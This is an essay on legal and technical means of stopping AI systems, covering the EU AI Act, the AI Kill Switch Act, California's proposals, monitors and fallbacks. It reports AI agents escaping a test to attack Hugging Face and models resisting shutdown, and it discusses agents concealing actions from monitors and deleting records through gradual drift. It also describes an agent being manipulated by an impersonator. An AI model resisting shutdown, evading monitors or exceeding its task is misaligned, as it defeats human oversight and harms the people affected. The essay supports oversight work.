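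The database also leaves out successful stops, since there may be no incident to report if an engineer stops a faulty agent before it hurts anyone. The 80 percent figure therefore describes harms that became public, and the share of all dangerous malfunctions that nobody stops is probably lower. It seems more useful to know whether people lacked the authority to stop a system or the means to do so, because the two problems need different remedies. For example, a new legal power would do little to help people stop a robot that has no working stop control.

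Perez examined 40 laws, policies and company frameworks from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding duties about stopping AI systems. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what records to keep and when the system may run again. Courts and regulators have other powers to halt dangerous activity, but he finds these powers weak against small harms that add up and against disasters that unfold too fast for officials to gather evidence.

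### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants. It requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

The company that supplies the system must build in this ability. The organisation that uses it must arrange the oversight, largely by following the supplier's instructions. Under Article 26, that organisation must also suspend the system if it has reason to think the system poses certain risks. This duty is the closest the Act comes to a trigger for users, but Perez objects that it does not specify how much evidence they need or what must happen before they resume use.

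Perez also doubts that the person assigned to stop a system can do so reliably. People tend to trust a machine even when it is wrong, and they are bad at watching for rare events, as Bainbridge warned in 1983. Perez cites a review of 41 policies on human oversight, which concluded that the policies make algorithms seem acceptable by relying on checks that people cannot perform. He suggests the safest design may sometimes be a machine that stops itself and then calls a person, which is how an automatic pause works.

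### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026 Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that would let the US government stop AI systems. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

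These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off all its users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down completely. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

The department could order a stop after a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside structured testing:

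- somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- the system conceals its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, tell users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the stop would stay in force in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. A company that used all 48 hours could therefore wait a week for its first answer, though it could also go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying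 an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill's sponsors present it as a response to the June withdrawal and another incident that summer, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test reached the open internet, and 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

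The bill might not have covered either case. In June, a tester had bypassed Fable's safeguards, but nobody had shown that this caused deaths or large losses, or that the model was pursuing a goal of its own. The July incident began in a test. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* objects that the bill's exemption for structured testing excludes exactly the kind of event that worried Congress. The department might answer that a test is no longer structured once the agents have escaped from it. Writing that into the bill would be safer than arguing about it during an attack.

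The same article compares the bill to the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption device with built-in government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip the following year, and the article argues that a mandatory off switch would also give attackers something to exploit. This seems overstated for models that run on their developers' servers, because Anthropic could already take its models offline in June and the bill sends orders to the company instead of giving officials a switch. The argument is stronger for AI inside power grids or banks, where an attacker who gained control of the switch could do great damage. The article also argues that foreign governments will hesitate to rely on American AI if Washington can turn it off, though the June order had raised that concern before the bill existed.

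The bill also lacks a rule for restarting. Perez describes a useful precedent in the US Clean Air Act. The Act lets the environmental regulator issue its own emergency order when there is no time for a lawsuit, but the order lasts at most 60 days. An AI order with a similar limit would work more like a pause, because officials would have to justify continuing it.

The House referred the bill to its Committee on Homeland Security, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 9917 (119th)*, a bill tracker, lists no hearings or amendments.

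### California's recommendations

On 18 November 2026 California published recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would have to develop independently verified plans for containing their models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set safety standards and require independent tests while companies train, release and run their models.

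The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The company would therefore normally get the first chance to act. That makes sense because the company knows its system best, but it adds a step when time is short. The law would need to define how long a company may take before its delay counts as a refusal.

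Developers of large systems would have to be able to shut them down and demonstrate that they can, much as nuclear regulators require crews to prove on a simulator that they can act in time. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 48 hours. The federal bill currently allows 15 days, which would be far too slow if officials relied on those reports to decide on an emergency stop.

Much of the evidence about a model's safety would come from outside auditors, who may not be fully independent. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told a state hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The panel that made the recommendations suggested licensing auditors and considering whether the state should assign them to companies.

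A state order under the plan could also cut off users around the world, as the federal order did in June, because many of the largest AI companies have their headquarters in California. The recommendations are not yet law. State legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on shutdown authority.

| | EU AI Act, Article 14 | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
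|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Law, applying in stages | Bill in committee | No bill yet |
| Systems covered | High-risk uses | Expensive models from companies with large AI revenue | Large AI systems |
| Who may order a stop | Article does not specify | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials, if a company refuses to act |
| Trigger | Article does not specify | A covered incident | An emergency |

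### Stopping a system and pacing development

Proposals to pace AI development control how soon companies build or use a stronger system, whereas an emergency stop halts one that is already running. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies and having the companies coordinate checkpoints as their models improve. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. In November, Amodei suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. California's recommendations include a related power to cap the use of AI in designing its successors.

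A wait of this kind gives people weeks to study a model before the next one arrives. It might prevent some emergencies and shorten the time people need to understand others (U in the time condition). But if an agent that a bank has used since March starts deleting records in June, a 90-day wait between models cannot stop it. An emergency stop can save the records, but it gives nobody time to decide whether the next model is safe to build. Perez expects complex AI systems to fail whatever the pace of development, so he thinks governments need stopping powers regardless.

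### Control split among several companies

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to order stock. A developer runs the model, the shop supplies passwords and a spending limit, and a cloud provider hosts the program that connects them. One night the agent starts ordering a thousand times too much. The developer could stop the model but may not know what the agent is buying. The shop's staff would recognise the mistake but are asleep. The cloud provider could shut down the program but has no reason to suspect anything.

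Perez argues that each of these companies can stop part of a system, but none has the authority to stop all of it. Even if one stops its part, orders the agent has already sent may still go through. In the Hugging Face incident, the victim could block the intrusion but did not know where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents.

His main remedy is a legal duty to keep a working stop at every point where someone can halt an agent. Regulators would also have emergency power over infrastructure such as cloud services, and the right to see the evidence they need.

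Having several stops helps because a model acts only through ordinary software. If the model produces an instruction to send a payment, a program with access to the account must carry it out. The shop can therefore stop payments by cancelling the agent's password, even if the model keeps producing instructions. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, so a stop must not depend on the system's cooperation.

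A person who notices a problem also needs a way to reach someone who may act on it. After a fire at a Chevron refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. An AI company could similarly give customers and outside victims an emergency contact with the authority to suspend an agent.

Businesses can settle some of this in contracts. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* advises companies to consider who controls the AI inside software they buy and who is responsible if it causes harm. But contracts bind only the companies that sign them. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one organisation governs, agents that share a set of rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. Stopping this last group therefore requires shared infrastructure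 and cooperation among many parties.

### Copies that run elsewhere

The June order could work because Fable and Mythos ran on servers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The developer can withdraw its own service but cannot recall the copies.

Stopping most of an AI system's copies still delays the damage. Suppose a system runs 900 copies, 300 at each of three cloud providers, and together they need two hours to do irreversible damage. If two providers stop their copies immediately, the remaining 300 work at a third of the speed and need six hours. That may be long enough to reach the third provider. But if the remaining copies can start new ones elsewhere, most of the delay could disappear.

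An emergency power over cloud providers would help stop copies in large data centres, even if the developer has lost control of those copies. Perez also mentions research on building off switches into the chips that run AI models. Such a switch could stop copies that no cloud provider hosts, but only on chips that contain it. An attacker who learned to trigger it could also stop many legitimate systems.

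A government's orders also apply only within its borders unless other countries cooperate. Even stopping one model completely may leave similar models running. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same software flaws that Fable had found. If that is right, the June order took Fable off the market, but the ability that worried the government was still available in another model.

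For models that people can copy freely, the best time to intervene is before the developer publishes the weights. Afterwards, it may be more practical to protect likely targets, for instance by fixing software flaws.

### Drift with no single alarming step

An agent can go badly wrong without any single step looking alarming. Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its customer records. The agent merges duplicates, deletes records that seem out of date, requests wider access to find more of them, and then deletes accounts that customers still use. Each step follows sensibly from the last, so a trigger that examines one step at a time may never pause the agent.

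The US price bands for single shares can miss a slow fall in the same way, but the market-wide rule measures from a fixed point, the previous day's close. A monitor for AI agents should likewise compare an agent's actions with its original task, and keep running totals of records deleted, money spent and permissions gained.

Early results are encouraging. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a monitor detected 94.7 percent of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If an agent takes a step every 10 seconds, the average warning is 37 seconds. An automatic pause could easily start in that time, but a person could hardly read the agent's recent history. The monitor would also miss 53 of every 1,000 violations, which matters when there are many agents.

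Officials deciding whether to intervene also cannot assume that a fall in reported incidents means AI systems have become safer, because more capable systems may avoid misbehaviour that people would notice and correct.

### False alarms and attackers who trip the pause

If dangerous behaviour is rare, even an accurate trigger will mostly stop harmless agents. Suppose 100 of a million agents are doing something dangerous. A trigger that catches 99 percent of these and wrongly stops 0.1 percent of the rest would pause 99 dangerous agents and about 1,000 harmless ones. If each alarm paused all the agents, the service would hardly run.

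The stop should therefore match the strength of the evidence. A weak signal might pause one agent or block one kind of action, while halting the whole service would need several independent signs of serious harm. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the ability to suspend one account, which fits this approach.

False alarms matter less if people can carry on in another way. When the filter on Fable blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to an older model. The company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer attacks. This is practical partly because most users still get an answer.

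An attacker may trip a pause to interrupt a service. An agent may also obey a stop order from somebody with no right to give one. Perez describes a stranger who posed as an agent's owner and got it to shut itself down, delete its files and give him control. Broad stop orders therefore need proof of who sent them, delivered through a channel the agent cannot alter.

Too much protection against misuse can make a stop useless. Washington's transit authority once did not publicize the emergency buttons on its escalators because it feared pranksters would press them. It put up prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled him. After a person died on an escalator at a station near Boston in 2026, the local transit authority ran a campaign encouraging people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person that July, somebody stopped it within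 about two minutes.

An AI service could let customers pause their own agents instantly, without giving a reason, but require two authorised people to confirm an order to stop every customer's agents. Two such people would have to be on duty at all hours, or the harm could happen before they confirmed the order.

### When people cannot work without the system

The more heavily people depend on an AI system, the more damage stopping it does. CyberScoop warns that agents are becoming part of banking, power grids and water systems. Officials may hesitate to order a shutdown that would disrupt these services, even when the system is causing harm.

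Suppose a hospital has 600 scans to read each day, and its staff can read only 400 without an AI system. A one-hour pause would hardly matter, but an 18-day stop, like the one in June, would leave 3,600 scans unread. If staff could then read 700 a day with the system running again, clearing the backlog would take 36 days. But if only 150 scans a day are urgent and staff can tell which ones, they can read all of those on time throughout the stop.

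A fallback therefore does not have to replace the whole system, as long as the hospital has decided what to do first. Staff also need to practise without AI, because a hospital that has not read scans by hand for five years may no longer be able to read 400 a day.

Another option is to switch to a different model. In June, Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the AI Kill Switch Act lists switching to a backup or an earlier version among the milder measures officials should consider. But an earlier version may share the fault that caused the stop, and a backup from another company may run in the same data centre. The backup could also become overloaded if thousands of customers switch to it within an hour. Customers would have to test switching beforehand and reserve enough capacity.

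Developers could also keep AI systems running for essential services while cutting off other customers. To do this, they must already know which customers are hospitals or utilities and be able to separate them from the rest, which Anthropic could not do with foreign users in June. If developers kept a list of essential customers, attackers would want to use those accounts, and companies would lobby to be on the list.

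Stopping the AI may not restore the service it has disrupted. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Shutting down the agent would stop the diversion, but the plants might need days to return to full capacity. In September 2026, a bloom of bacteria in the sea shut down most of Israel's desalination. A country that relies on desalination needs enough stored water to last until the plants restart, whatever caused them to stop.
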